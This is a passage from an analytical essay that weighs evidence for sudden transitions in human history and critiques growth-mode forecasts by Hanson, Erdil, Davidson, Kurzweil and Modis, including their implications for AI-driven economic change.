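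Records of individual industries could show a change too small to see in total output. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the exchange with Garfinkel that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most people farmed. Hanson's model implies that something was already doubling every 15 years or so when it was still a tiny part of the economy. One candidate he found was the number of scientific journals, which doubled about every 15 years from 1750. But the number of engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20, so he had several series to choose from. A convincing test would require choosing the industry before looking up how fast it grew.

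## Sudden change in the records of past societies

Estimates of early output are too rough to show whether growth came in phases, but ruins, texts and old timber preserve other signs of sudden change. Researchers can work out from these roughly how large a state was, whether its officials could write, and sometimes the exact year villagers cut the beams for their houses. The records also cover many separate societies, so researchers can test premise 2, that a threshold caused the great shifts, on more than one case.

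### A single scale of complexity

The largest collection of such evidence is Seshat, a databank that records the judgements of historians and archaeologists as numbers. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, chose 30 locations around the world and described the societies that held each one, century by century, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. The resulting 414 entries each had 51 variables, which the team combined into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money.

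Principal component analysis treats each society as a point in a space with nine axes, one for each characteristic, and finds the line along which the societies differ most. This line, the first component, accounts for 77 per cent of the variation, and the nine characteristics contribute to it about equally. A society's position on the line is therefore a reasonable candidate for an order parameter, and it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient incomes.

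When Turchin and colleagues plotted this position over time, many locations showed long periods of little or no change interrupted by sudden large rises. This is close to what premise 1 describes, but the way the databank works could produce some of these rises. Where scholars have no evidence of change, the line stays flat, so a poorly documented millennium looks stable whether or not it was. A location also takes the score of whatever state controls it, so if an empire annexes a valley of farming villages, the valley's score jumps, although its inhabitants may live much as before. Turchin and colleagues mention the reverse problem, that some collapses don't appear in the data because another large state took over immediately.

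Missing evidence is a further difficulty. About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were unknown. The team estimated each one from the society's other traits, using relationships found in better-documented societies, and added random error. They did this 20 times to see how much the results varied. Dropping the incomplete entries would have removed nearly half the data, especially for small, early societies. But the estimates apply patterns from well-recorded societies to poorly recorded ones, and the records are often poorest for the small, early societies from which states developed.

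To test whether the patterns hold across regions, the team predicted the traits of each world region from the other nine. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical score was 0.91 for North America, 0.70 for East Asia and 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight usable entries. The test supports the idea that size, government and writing tend to develop together, but the result would be the same whether they did so gradually or abruptly.

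### Two thresholds in a cloud of points

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for thresholds in the same data. They used the second component, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation. It is high when a society has a lot of writing, texts and money for its overall level of complexity, and low when it has a large territory and population instead.

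Shin and colleagues ordered the societies by overall complexity and averaged the second component over a sliding window. The average falls at first, turns upwards at a complexity score of about −2.5, and turns down again at about −0.5. They call the first turn the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. In their interpretation, societies first grow in size until poor record-keeping holds them back, then improve their writing and money, which allows them to grow again.

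A plausible mechanism for this is that a growing group may need officials and records to stay together, because the number of pairs who have to get along rises faster than the number of people. A group of 6 contains 15 pairs, and a group of 12 contains 66. Japan's Kansai region seems to fit. Its score rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. By 600 it had a national treasury, a script modelled on Chinese and a formal law code, and its rulers controlled far more land.

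However, the zigzag would also appear without any mechanism linking size to writing. Suppose size rises steadily from 0 to 10, while the score for writing and money stays at 0 until size reaches 3, climbs to 10 when size is 7, and then stops rising because the coders have no higher category.

| Size | Writing and money | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |
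| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The difference falls, rises and falls again, as in the Seshat data. Any trait that societies lack at first, acquire midway and then hold at the top of the scale will produce two turning points, even if societies copied it from a neighbour for religious reasons and never needed it in order to grow. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling in the coding might explain why the largest societies look so alike. They found the turning points mainly by inspecting graphs and describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers".

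Societies that stopped growing until they could write would be better evidence. Cahokia, the large Native American settlement near modern St Louis, had no writing and peaked at −2.57 in about 1200, just short of the Scale Threshold. But the Inca passed both thresholds with a second component of −2.26, which means very little writing or money for a society of their size. They had no writing but kept records on knotted cords, so writing was not strictly necessary for a vast empire, though some system of records may have been. Shin and colleagues suspect that most American societies stayed small because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads. Their sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, so any conclusion about the Americas is provisional.

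A threshold between two stable states should also leave few societies between them. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 Seshat societies into five clusters that fall into two broad types, which appears to support the model. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters but concluded that they were probably an artefact. Records for different regions begin at different dates and levels of complexity, so entries can cluster near common starting points even if societies do not tend to stay there.

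More studies of this kind may not settle the matter. According to the scoping review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of the eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity draw on Seshat, so a false pattern produced by its coding could appear in several of them.

### The Axial Age

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that a worldwide shift in ideas, rather than in size or wealth, took place between about 800 and 200 BC. In his account, thinkers in China, India, Iran, Palestine and Greece began to question inherited customs and to judge conduct by universal standards. He called this period the Axial Age. The regions had limited contact with one another, so a simultaneous change in all five would be striking.

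Daniel Mullins and colleagues tested the idea in *A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (2018). They used Seshat data on societies across Africa, Europe and Asia in the last two millennia BC and the first millennium AD. Advocates of the Axial Age thought the change was marked by traits such as moralising religion, laws that apply to everyone and limits on the power of rulers. Mullins and colleagues found important examples of these traits hundreds and sometimes thousands of years before 800 BC. They concluded that the evidence undermines the idea of an axial age confined to one period and a few places.

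This is strong evidence against the claim that the ideas were new, but weaker evidence against a rapid spread, because the first appearance of a trait is not a good order parameter. A few bubbles form in a pan long before all the water has boiled away. The share of people who lived under such laws or held such beliefs would be a better measure, and it could have risen quickly after 800 BC even if the ideas were old. It might also have risen simply because large empires conquered their neighbours. Defenders of Jaspers can object that he was interested in a new habit of critical reflection, which a list of institutions may miss. They would then need another way to date that habit for their claim to be testable.

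### Foragers as a gas, farmers as a liquid

*Exploring Phenomenological Models for Societal and Technological Transitions of the Neolithic Revolution* (LePoire, 2023) takes the analogy with physics more literally. It compares scattered foragers to a gas, settled farmers to a liquid, and competition for land to the pressure that makes the gas condense. In the model, a forager needs ten times as much land as a farmer. As foragers multiply, land becomes scarce and a few of them take up farming, although it is harder work. Farming families have more children, which makes land scarcer and pushes more foragers into farming.

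The feedback is weaker than it sounds, because a band that switches to farming needs only a tenth of its former land, which immediately relieves the pressure. Its numbers must grow tenfold before the land is full again, which takes about 2,300 years at 0.1 per cent a year. In a real gas, attraction between the molecules makes condensation possible, but LePoire's model of farming has no obvious equivalent to this attraction. The comparison would be closer if people benefited more from farming when their neighbours farmed too, perhaps because they could share stores and defences.

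To date the transition to farming, LePoire took a list of events from the geographer Jared Diamond, counted each as equally important and fitted an S-curve. The curve's midpoint falls about 9,000 years ago, and its rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 9,000 years, which is too long for a brief shift between steady periods. The dates also depend on which events the compiler chose. If Diamond had ended his list with the first villages rather than with metal tools, farming would appear to have arrived earlier and faster.

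LePoire applies a similar method to early civilisations, using the lifespans of leading states, and finds a midpoint near 600 BC, in the middle of the Axial Age. He also connects this date with the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations, although that happened about six centuries earlier. He treats the models as a source of qualitative questions, such as whether a transition can reverse, rather than as a quantitative account of what happened. He says that the change to farming was often irreversible, but that villages could join a centralised state and leave it again as the risks of famine and war changed. Archaeologists could investigate both claims without accepting his curves.

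### Recovery that slows before a collapse

The evidence so far concerns what societies looked like before and after a change. Early-warning signals could show that a society was approaching a tipping point. A stable society recovers from a bad harvest or a riot, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. In an effect called critical slowing down, a society near a tipping point recovers more slowly, as the ball would in a shallower bowl.

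In the simplest model, a society's distance from its normal state next year is φ times its distance this year, plus a new random shock. If φ is 0.5, the effect of a shock halves each year. As φ approaches 1, the effects of shocks last longer and accumulate. The variance of the distance, which measures the size of the fluctuations, is the variance of the yearly shocks divided by 1 − φ².

| φ | Years for half of a shock to disappear | Variance (yearly shocks = 1) |
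|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |

φ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. A researcher who cannot observe how stable a society was can therefore look for a rise in both autocorrelation and variance.

In 2016, Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for early warning signs of population collapse in Neolithic Europe, where many regions had a population boom after farming arrived, followed by a collapse. In seven of the nine regions they studied, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. They estimated population by adding up radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more remains for archaeologists to date. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports this assumption by showing that the dates correlate with the proportion of young people in cemeteries, which is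 high when a population is growing.

Radiocarbon dates are hard to use for this test. A single date usually covers a century or more, so adding many of them together smooths the record and makes neighbouring years look alike. Smoothing alone raises autocorrelation throughout the record, but it can create a rising trend if the precision or number of dates changes over time. Downey, Haas and Shennan simulated several such errors and judged them unlikely to explain the signals.

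The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest left a much sharper record, because tree rings show the year each timber was felled. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted felled trees year by year from about AD 500 to 1300. Construction rose and fell several times, and the falls coincided with the break-up of communities and new styles of building and pottery. The team treated tree-felling as an indirect sign of people's confidence in the existing order. Their theoretical model resembles the one in which conformity holds a society in one state until it jumps to another.

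They removed the long-term trend from the counts and measured autocorrelation in a moving window. It rose before four of the five downturns. From a comparison with 1,000 randomised series, they estimated the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.0038. Variance also rose. Poor weather for maize did not explain the downturns, since equally bad spells had passed without a collapse, and construction had begun to fall before the drought of the mid-1100s. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* gives drought a larger role, both in that decline and after 1200, when the whole Southwest could probably support fewer farmers. The two accounts are compatible if the societies were already fragile when the droughts came.

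The last downturn, the most drastic of the five changes, was the only one that came without a clear warning. It ended with all the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the data were too noisy or that a severe turn in the climate made this case different. They also divided the final period at 1217, when construction dropped sharply, although archaeologists do not recognise a new cultural period at that date.

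An increase in the number of timbers counted can also produce a false warning signal. Suppose that building activity always fluctuates by 20 per cent around its average, with a true autocorrelation of 0.5, and that the number of surviving timbers varies randomly around the true level. With an average of 10 timbers a year, this random variation lowers the measured autocorrelation to 0.14. With an average of 100, the measured autocorrelation is 0.40 and the variance has risen from 14 to 500, although society recovers from shocks as before. Subtracting the trend does not remove the effect. The effect matters here because the team analysed periods in which construction was growing.

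### Looking only at societies that collapsed

A more general objection concerns the choice of cases. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that needs a minimum size to survive. It normally stayed near 500 and died out if it fell below about 250. Conditions never changed, so there was no approaching tipping point to warn of. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs.

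Boettiger and Hastings found that variance and autocorrelation rose more often just before these collapses than in a random sample of runs. A population that falls from 500 to 250 by chance must take many steps in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and must go unusually far from its average, which raises the variance. A researcher who studies only collapses will select these chance declines and may mistake them for systems that were losing stability. This error is called the prosecutor's fallacy, after court cases in which a prosecutor confuses the small chance that an innocent person fits the evidence with the chance that a person who fits it is innocent.

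The objection applies to both archaeological studies, because each analysed the period before known downturns. But Scheffer and colleagues examined successive periods in one region rather than picking famous collapses from around the world. A later paper on the same problem, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), also provides a partial defence. It argues that a collapse due to chance alone must happen fast compared with the system's usual pace, and so must any signal before it. If Pueblo communities normally recovered from a shock within a few years, a rise in autocorrelation over several decades is hard to attribute to chance. However, their normal recovery time can only be estimated from the same data.

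Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of a system, including some that do not collapse. Archaeologists cannot run such experiments, but they can compare societies that changed in different ways. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares Mesa Verde and Zuni, two regions of the US Southwest. The change was drastic in Mesa Verde but not in Zuni. Settlement sizes became more varied before both changes, while social institutions did so only before the drastic one. The variety of institutions may therefore be the more informative measure, though two cases are too few to establish this.

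Results outside archaeology also give reason for caution. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce the signals but never undergo a critical transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, used fairly simple ecological models to show that the opposite error is also possible. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before every known crash but also on seven occasions when no crash followed, and that autocorrelation gave no sign of slowing down. Even for lakes, which ecologists can monitor far more closely than a Neolithic village, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found the signals of limited use. The archaeological signals are therefore a reason to look for other evidence that a society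 was losing stability, such as the growing violence that Scheffer and colleagues cite for the end of three Pueblo periods.

### Many regional shifts, or one

Even if all these regional signals were genuine, they would not show a shift of civilisation as a whole. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BC, some 4,600 years before Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, which were near it in about AD 1000. The Neolithic declines in Europe were closer together in time but still spread out. According to the pollen evidence in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic*, forest grew back over abandoned land in southern Sweden most strongly around 3100 BC, and in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BC. These declines also did not end farming. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes repeated booms and busts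 within a population that grew in the long run.

Abrupt regional changes can produce a gradual change in the world total. If every region completes its transition in 200 years, but the starting dates are spread evenly over 4,000 years, the share of the world that has changed takes about 3,200 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. For the world to shift quickly, a change in one region must push others over their thresholds, through trade, conquest or imitation. This could not have happened between the Americas and the rest of the world before 1500, because they had almost no contact.

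That isolation helps archaeologists test premise 2, because they can compare the dozen or so independent origins of farming and the several independent origins of states. Industrialisation had a single origin and spread across a connected world within about two centuries, so it is a much better candidate for a shift of civilisation as a whole. The evidence that could best establish a threshold mechanism therefore comes from transitions that were not worldwide.

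## Forecasting the next transition from earlier ones

Premise 3 is that the record of past transitions shows how soon the next may come and how large it may be. Such a forecast is called an outside view because it relies on similar past cases instead of a detailed model of the present one. The forecaster doesn't need to know what will cause the next transition, but must decide which past cases are similar, how to measure them, and whether so few cases can support a forecast.

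### Hanson's extrapolation

*A note on historical economic growth* describes Robin Hanson's paper on growth modes as the main attempt to explore whether an even faster mode could follow the present one. The forecast in the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper rests on four assumptions.

1. World output has grown in a few exponential modes.
2. A faster mode is possible, and the economy can reach it before it meets physical limits.
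3. The amount by which output grows during a mode varies from mode to mode, but the range it varies within stays the same over time.
4. The same is true of the factor by which growth speeds up from one mode to the next.

If all four hold, each past mode is a fair sample of what the next transition could be like. In Hanson's preferred fit, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 240 between hunting and farming and about 150 between farming and industry. He added a third factor, also about 150, by treating the evolution of animal brains as the mode before hunting, with the largest brains doubling in size roughly every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

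This estimate is less precise than Hanson suggested. One of the three factors compares brains with economies. The calculation also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which Hanson's fit projects for industry eventually but the world economy has never reached. If it starts instead from the 19 years that output took to double after 2000, the same factors give about four to seven weeks, so the forecast is still measured in weeks. Hanson's other fit, the sum of four exponentials, doesn't support that forecast. It includes the mode with a 58-year doubling time, and the speed-ups before and after this mode were much smaller, so the sample values for the next doubling time run from about 0.05 years (less than three weeks) to 4 years.

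The dates vary even more. The table shows when the next mode would arrive if the present one lasted as long as each earlier mode.

| Present mode lasts as long as | Sum of four exponentials | Preferred fit, measured by total output | Preferred fit, measured by the mode's own growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58-year mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
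| Animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson published them, including both dates from his preferred fit when he compared total output across economic modes. He obtained the later dates by counting industry's doublings from 2020, the year it overtakes farming in that fit. Farming doubled about 7.6 times while it was dominant, and the same number of industrial doublings, at 6.3 years each, leads to 2067. This method is defensible, but nothing in the record favours it, and it moves the forecast by 80 to 90 years.

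Hanson's forecasts changed over time. In a mailing-list message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In a paper published the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson 1998), he instead used the supply and demand of investment capital and estimated roughly a century and a half. By December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is a fair assessment of the evidence.

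The method can also be tested on the previous transition, from farming to industry. A forecaster in the farming era who knew that hunting had lasted 8.9 doublings might have expected farming to last as many. Since the farming economy doubled every 909 years, this forecast would have had industry becoming dominant in about AD 3200, some 1,200 years later than in Hanson's fit. That error of 1.3 doublings is small for a forecast based on one case, but the forecast would have been of little use to anyone living in 1700.

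### Erdil's calculation

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's figures to calculate probabilities. He left out animal brains and the 58-year mode. He put foraging at 8.9 doublings, farming at 7.5, and the industrial phase at about 10 so far.

In his main model, Erdil assumes that a phase is equally likely to end in every doubling, however long it has lasted. Phase lengths then follow an exponential distribution with an unknown rate λ, the average number of endings per doubling. For λ he chose the Jeffreys prior, here proportional to 1/λ, which is a standard choice for assuming as little as possible.

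The two completed phases total 16.4 doublings, so they multiply the prior by λ²e^(−16.4λ). The present phase has survived 10 doublings, which multiplies the result by e^(−10λ). After both steps, the probability of each value of λ is proportional to λe^(−26.4λ). Erdil found his percentiles by simulation and gave no formula, but the model can be solved exactly. Averaging the chance of surviving x more doublings over all values of λ gives

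P(more than x further doublings) = (26.4/(26.4 + x))²

For x = 2 this is 0.86, so the chance that the phase ends within two doublings is about 14 per cent, as Erdil reported. The median is about 10.9 further doublings, or nearly 220 years if output keeps doubling every 20 years. At that rate, the model gives a 29 per cent chance of a transition within the next century (five doublings), based on much the same data as Hanson used.

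Erdil's text also gives a median of about seven doublings, which is best read as a rough illustration. It comes from assuming that the phase has a fixed 10 per cent chance of ending in each doubling, since 0.9 multiplied by itself about seven times is roughly a half. But two endings in 26.4 doublings is a rate of 7.6 per cent, which gives a median of about nine. The full model also allows for the possibility that the true rate is much lower, which raises the median to 10.9.

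Erdil used the calculation mainly to check forecasts about artificial intelligence. A probability of 14 per cent means odds of about six to one against a transition within two doublings. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is six times as likely to appear if the transition is that close as if it isn't. Erdil thought the evidence available in 2022 fell far short of that. He made this judgement before most of the measured progress in AI, so it is now less reliable than his estimate of how strong the evidence must be.

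Erdil estimated that if a transition happened in the next hundred years or so, there was about a 65 per cent chance that AI would cause it. He saw no plausible way for any other foreseeable technology to do so, but he went no higher because the cause might be something nobody has noticed yet. He pointed out that industry was not growing especially fast in 1400, and few people then could have identified it as the basis of the next economy.

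### What counts as a phase

The formula extends to any number of completed phases, k. If T is the total number of doublings so far, including those of the present phase, the chance of more than x further doublings is (T/(T + x))ᵏ. The table applies this to four ways of counting. The second is Erdil's, and neither he nor Hanson calculated the others.

| Completed phases | Doublings so far in the present phase | Ends within two doublings (%) | Ends within five doublings (%) | Median further doublings |
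|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10 | 10 | 22 | 17.5 |
| Foraging and farming | 10 | 14 | 29 | 10.9 |
| Animal brains, foraging and farming | 10 | 13 | 28 | 11.0 |
| Foraging, farming and the 58-year mode | 6.3 | 20 | 41 | 6.7 |

Someone who distrusts all figures from before farming would use the first row. The last row uses Hanson's sum of exponentials, in which the 58-year mode accounts for 3.2 doublings and the present mode had accounted for 6.3 by 2000. Counting the 58-year mode shortens the median wait by four doublings, or about 80 years. Hanson regarded this mode as a by-product of a slow transition, which is a good reason to leave it out. But English productivity seems to have risen in two steps, around 1600 and around 1810, so an intermediate phase is not absurd.

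Uncertainty about early population affects the forecast less than the choice of whether to count one stretch of history as a separate period. Hanson's figure for hunting starts from an estimate of 10,000 people in 2 million BC. If there were 100,000, hunting would have lasted 3.3 fewer doublings, and Erdil's median would fall only from 10.9 to 9.6.

The forecast depends most on the choice to measure history in doublings rather than years, so that choice needs justification. Erdil's two completed phases together lasted about two million years. If a phase were equally likely to end in each year, rather than in each doubling, the same reasoning would give a chance of about 0.004 per cent that the present one ends within 40 years.

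Hanson offers two explanations for why the timing of a new growth mode might depend on the size of the economy. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Both are plausible, but neither fits a constant chance of transition per doubling. If the yearly chance of discovery is proportional to output, the chance of a transition during each doubling is twice what it was during the one before, so a phase that has already lasted unusually long is likely to end soon. In Erdil's model, by contrast, each doubling that the phase survives is evidence that phases tend to last. The industrial phase has already lasted for more doublings than either phase before it, which suggests an earlier transition if discovery depends on output and a later one under Erdil's model.

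### Two cases and one word

Erdil's model has only two cases to forecast from, which is the obvious objection to it. The small sample makes its range very wide, which partly addresses the objection. The model gives a 10 per cent chance that the industrial phase ends within 1.4 doublings, or about 30 years, and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts more than 57 further doublings, or over 1,100 years. But this range covers only uncertainty about the rate, because the model assumes that phases exist, that they all share one rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution.

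Erdil tested the last assumption by trying a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer phases. By the same method, it gives a chance of only about 5 per cent that the present phase ends within two doublings. The median is about 175 further doublings, enough to multiply output by a number with 53 digits, and there is a one-in-four chance of more than 10,000 doublings. Erdil preferred the exponential because growth on that scale is probably physically impossible. That is a sensible reason, but it relies on physics rather than on the record of past phases. Even for the near future, where physical limits hardly matter, the two distributions give probabilities that differ almost threefold.

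Other critics questioned the word "phase". One argued that it makes three loosely related events look like instances of a single law, and that "epoch" or "period" would do this less. Erdil conceded that his calculation was not enough to justify the word, but replied that every forecast needs some model and that a standard economic model with steady growth fits the last ten thousand years far worse than his. He also cited the origin of life and the sudden diversification of animals in the Cambrian period as signs that such transitions are not rare.

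The reply justifies making a forecast, but it does not show that the lengths of past phases are informative. They are informative only if the causes that ended foraging and farming have something in common with whatever will end the industrial phase. If a warmer climate made farming possible and cheap coal helped bring about industry, the similarity between the two phases' lengths, 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, may be a coincidence. Adding the origin of life makes the problem worse, because it is less like the other cases.

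Another critic denied that the record shows separate phases, arguing that a hyperbolic process with random shocks often produces curves that look like a few exponentials joined together. He cited estimates that British output grew by about 0.6 per cent a year between 1476 and 1781, much faster than in most farming societies. Erdil, who had dated the start of the transition to the early seventeenth century, accepted that these figures favoured smooth acceleration and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. He still preferred phases for judging whether output might grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took. The critic objected that this had happened at most once, and that even this case relied on guesses about early populations. Erdil replied that it had happened twice, around each of the two transitions, and that the estimates were good enough to show it.

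An outside view does not favour either side here, because hyperbolic curves and sums of exponentials are both arguably outside views, as a comment in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* notes. Roodman's hyperbola, fitted to much the same history, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, whereas Erdil's model predicts that the present phase will last until about 2240.

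Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors" forecasts when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, without dividing history into phases. Davidson counted each year without success since 1956, when AI became a field of research, as a failed attempt. In his simplest version, the chance of success is 1 in 300 in the first year and 1 in (300 + n) after n failures. Given no success by the end of 2020, this implies a chance of about 4 per cent by 2036. Counting attempts by the growing amount of research and computing power raised the probability, and his central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

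Erdil considered these results similar to his own, but the agreement is weak confirmation, since both methods start from deliberately vague assumptions and then lower the odds because the event has not happened yet. Davidson's method does not assume that farming and industry were events of the same kind, but it does require a probability for the first year, which he chose by comparison with other ambitious research goals. It also leaves out most of what people know about how AI works. Finally, it forecasts a technology rather than an economic transition, and either could happen without the other.

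Both Erdil and Hanson have since put more weight on mechanisms. In 2023 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that automation could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They found this plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Their reasoning was that AI workers, unlike people, could multiply as fast as investment allowed, which would restore the feedback between output and innovation. In 2025 Erdil argued that AI able to do all remote work was more likely decades away than years. He based this on economics and engineering, and hardly at all on the lengths of past phases.

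Hanson kept his extrapolation for longer. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) still described the industrial transition as unfinished. In 2008 he expected the economy to double in between a week and a month in the next mode, and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* described a society of emulated human brains in which this happens. But since 2023 he has warned that falling birth rates could shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation for generations. If that happened, a forecast measured in doublings might still be right, but it would be almost no help in predicting when the next transition would come.

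### How much warning to expect

Erdil also claimed that signs of a transition appear less than half a doubling in advance. With output doubling every 20 years, people would have less than a decade of warning, so they could infer little about the rest of the century from the absence of signs today. Half a doubling in the farming era was about 450 years, easily long enough to include the early growth in England.

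AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched estimates of world output for doublings that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier doubling. It found two apparent cases. In one, output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. If these very uncertain figures are right, an economy can speed up sharply without first passing through a moderately fast stage.

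In a plain sum of exponentials, the length of the warning depends mainly on the new doubling time, and neither result shows that it depends on the old one. A sector that doubles every 15 years takes about a century to grow from 1 per cent of the economy to half, but one that doubles every two weeks would take about three months. Hanson's illustration has a slower transition because it assumes that the new mode blends with industry as gradually as industry blended with farming. In it, the growth rate rises by a barely measurable amount in 2040 and is 6 per cent above normal in 2041 (4.24 per cent a year instead of 4, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

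Forecasters cannot use a plain sum of exponentials to work out when a new, still tiny sector would become visible. If a sector that doubles every two weeks makes up half the economy in 2070, then ten years earlier it would have been more than 10⁷⁸ times smaller than the rest of the economy, far less than a single atom's worth of goods. Such a sector must begin suddenly at some point, and neither Hanson's dates nor Erdil's probabilities describe that start.

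### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Some writers try to make up for the shortage of cases by going back much further. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a technological singularity in 2045, opens *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with a chart of turning points since the formation of the Milky Way. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War. The intervals between events get shorter on both lists.

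*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives the equations that earlier researchers, including the social scientist Andrey Korotayev, fitted to these lists. The number of milestones per year in year t is about 2.05/(2029 − t) for Kurzweil's list and 1.89/(2027 − t) for Panov's, so each milestone arrives after roughly half the time remaining before the final date. The points lie close to a straight line when plotted with both scales logarithmic.

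These equations imply that, at the start of 2026, events as important as the Industrial Revolution should have been occurring every 18 months on Kurzweil's list and every six months on Panov's. Refitting the data also changes the final dates. Bellina and colleagues obtained 2058 for Kurzweil's list, with an error of 18 years either way, and 2016 for Panov's, which had already passed. They attribute the changes to the choice of the last data point and differences in fitting technique.

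Forecasts based on population also move later as new data comes in. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since AD 1 and found that the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2020 their formula gave more than three times the actual population. Using data up to 2020, Bellina and colleagues move the date to 2084. They also repeat von Foerster's remark that Charlemagne would have put the date about 300 years ahead of his time, and Napoleon only about 30.

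Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity disappears if growth happens in separate steps. From Kurzweil's list, they forecast milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the supposed singularity of 2058. But in their procedure, each gap between milestones is about two-thirds of the one before: 45 years, then 30, 20, 13 and so on. These gaps add up to about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would still occur by about 2103. Working in steps therefore only postpones the singularity by about 45 years.

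The chart in Kurzweil's book uses data collected by the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of its sharpest critics. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* how he compiled the data. He gathered 302 events from 15 timelines and grouped them into clusters, which he used to define 28 milestones. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

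To measure change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important. Change is therefore greater whenever milestones are closer together, so the acceleration is built into the definition. The assumption also makes the internet as important as the origin of life. If recent milestones are less important than older ones, some or all of the acceleration disappears.

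Modis fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. Under the exponential, new milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and every six days by 2022. That forecast has plainly failed. Under the S-curve, the next ones would come in 2033 and 2078, with longer and longer gaps afterwards. Modis prefers the S-curve and argues that all natural growth levels off. He must be right in the long run, but his S-curves don't reliably show when growth will level off. In the same chapter, he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from the 3.1 billion on Intel's 2012 processor before levelling off in the late 2020s. In 2021, Apple put 57 billion on a single chip, about 18 times as many as Intel's.

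Modis's more damaging objection is that people know more about recent events than distant ones and forget what once seemed important. When a friend told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered if anyone would remember it in a thousand years. He concluded that fading memory could produce the whole pattern without any acceleration in history. Veneer Magazine adds that a chart like Kurzweil's, with both scales logarithmic, always places the singularity at time zero, which is the present.

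To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that a compiler picks about one event for every halving of the distance to the present, such as events from 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago. The intervals between events also roughly halve each time, so they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, leading to the compiler's own time. Modis's milestones come close to this pattern, since each is on average about 2.2 times nearer to the present than the one before. His method encouraged it, because he looked for clusters on a logarithmic time scale. His list also becomes more detailed as it approaches humans. For example, the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs share one entry, but the first orangutans have their own.

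Selection can explain why the published fits agree within two years even though Panov worked from a different list, so the agreement gives defenders little support. Both compilers looked back from about the same time, and selection should make both lists point to a date near their own. Defenders can add that geologists date events such as the Cambrian explosion from rocks, which do not depend on human memory. But rocks also preserve the recent past better than the distant past, and someone still has to decide which fossils mark a turning point.

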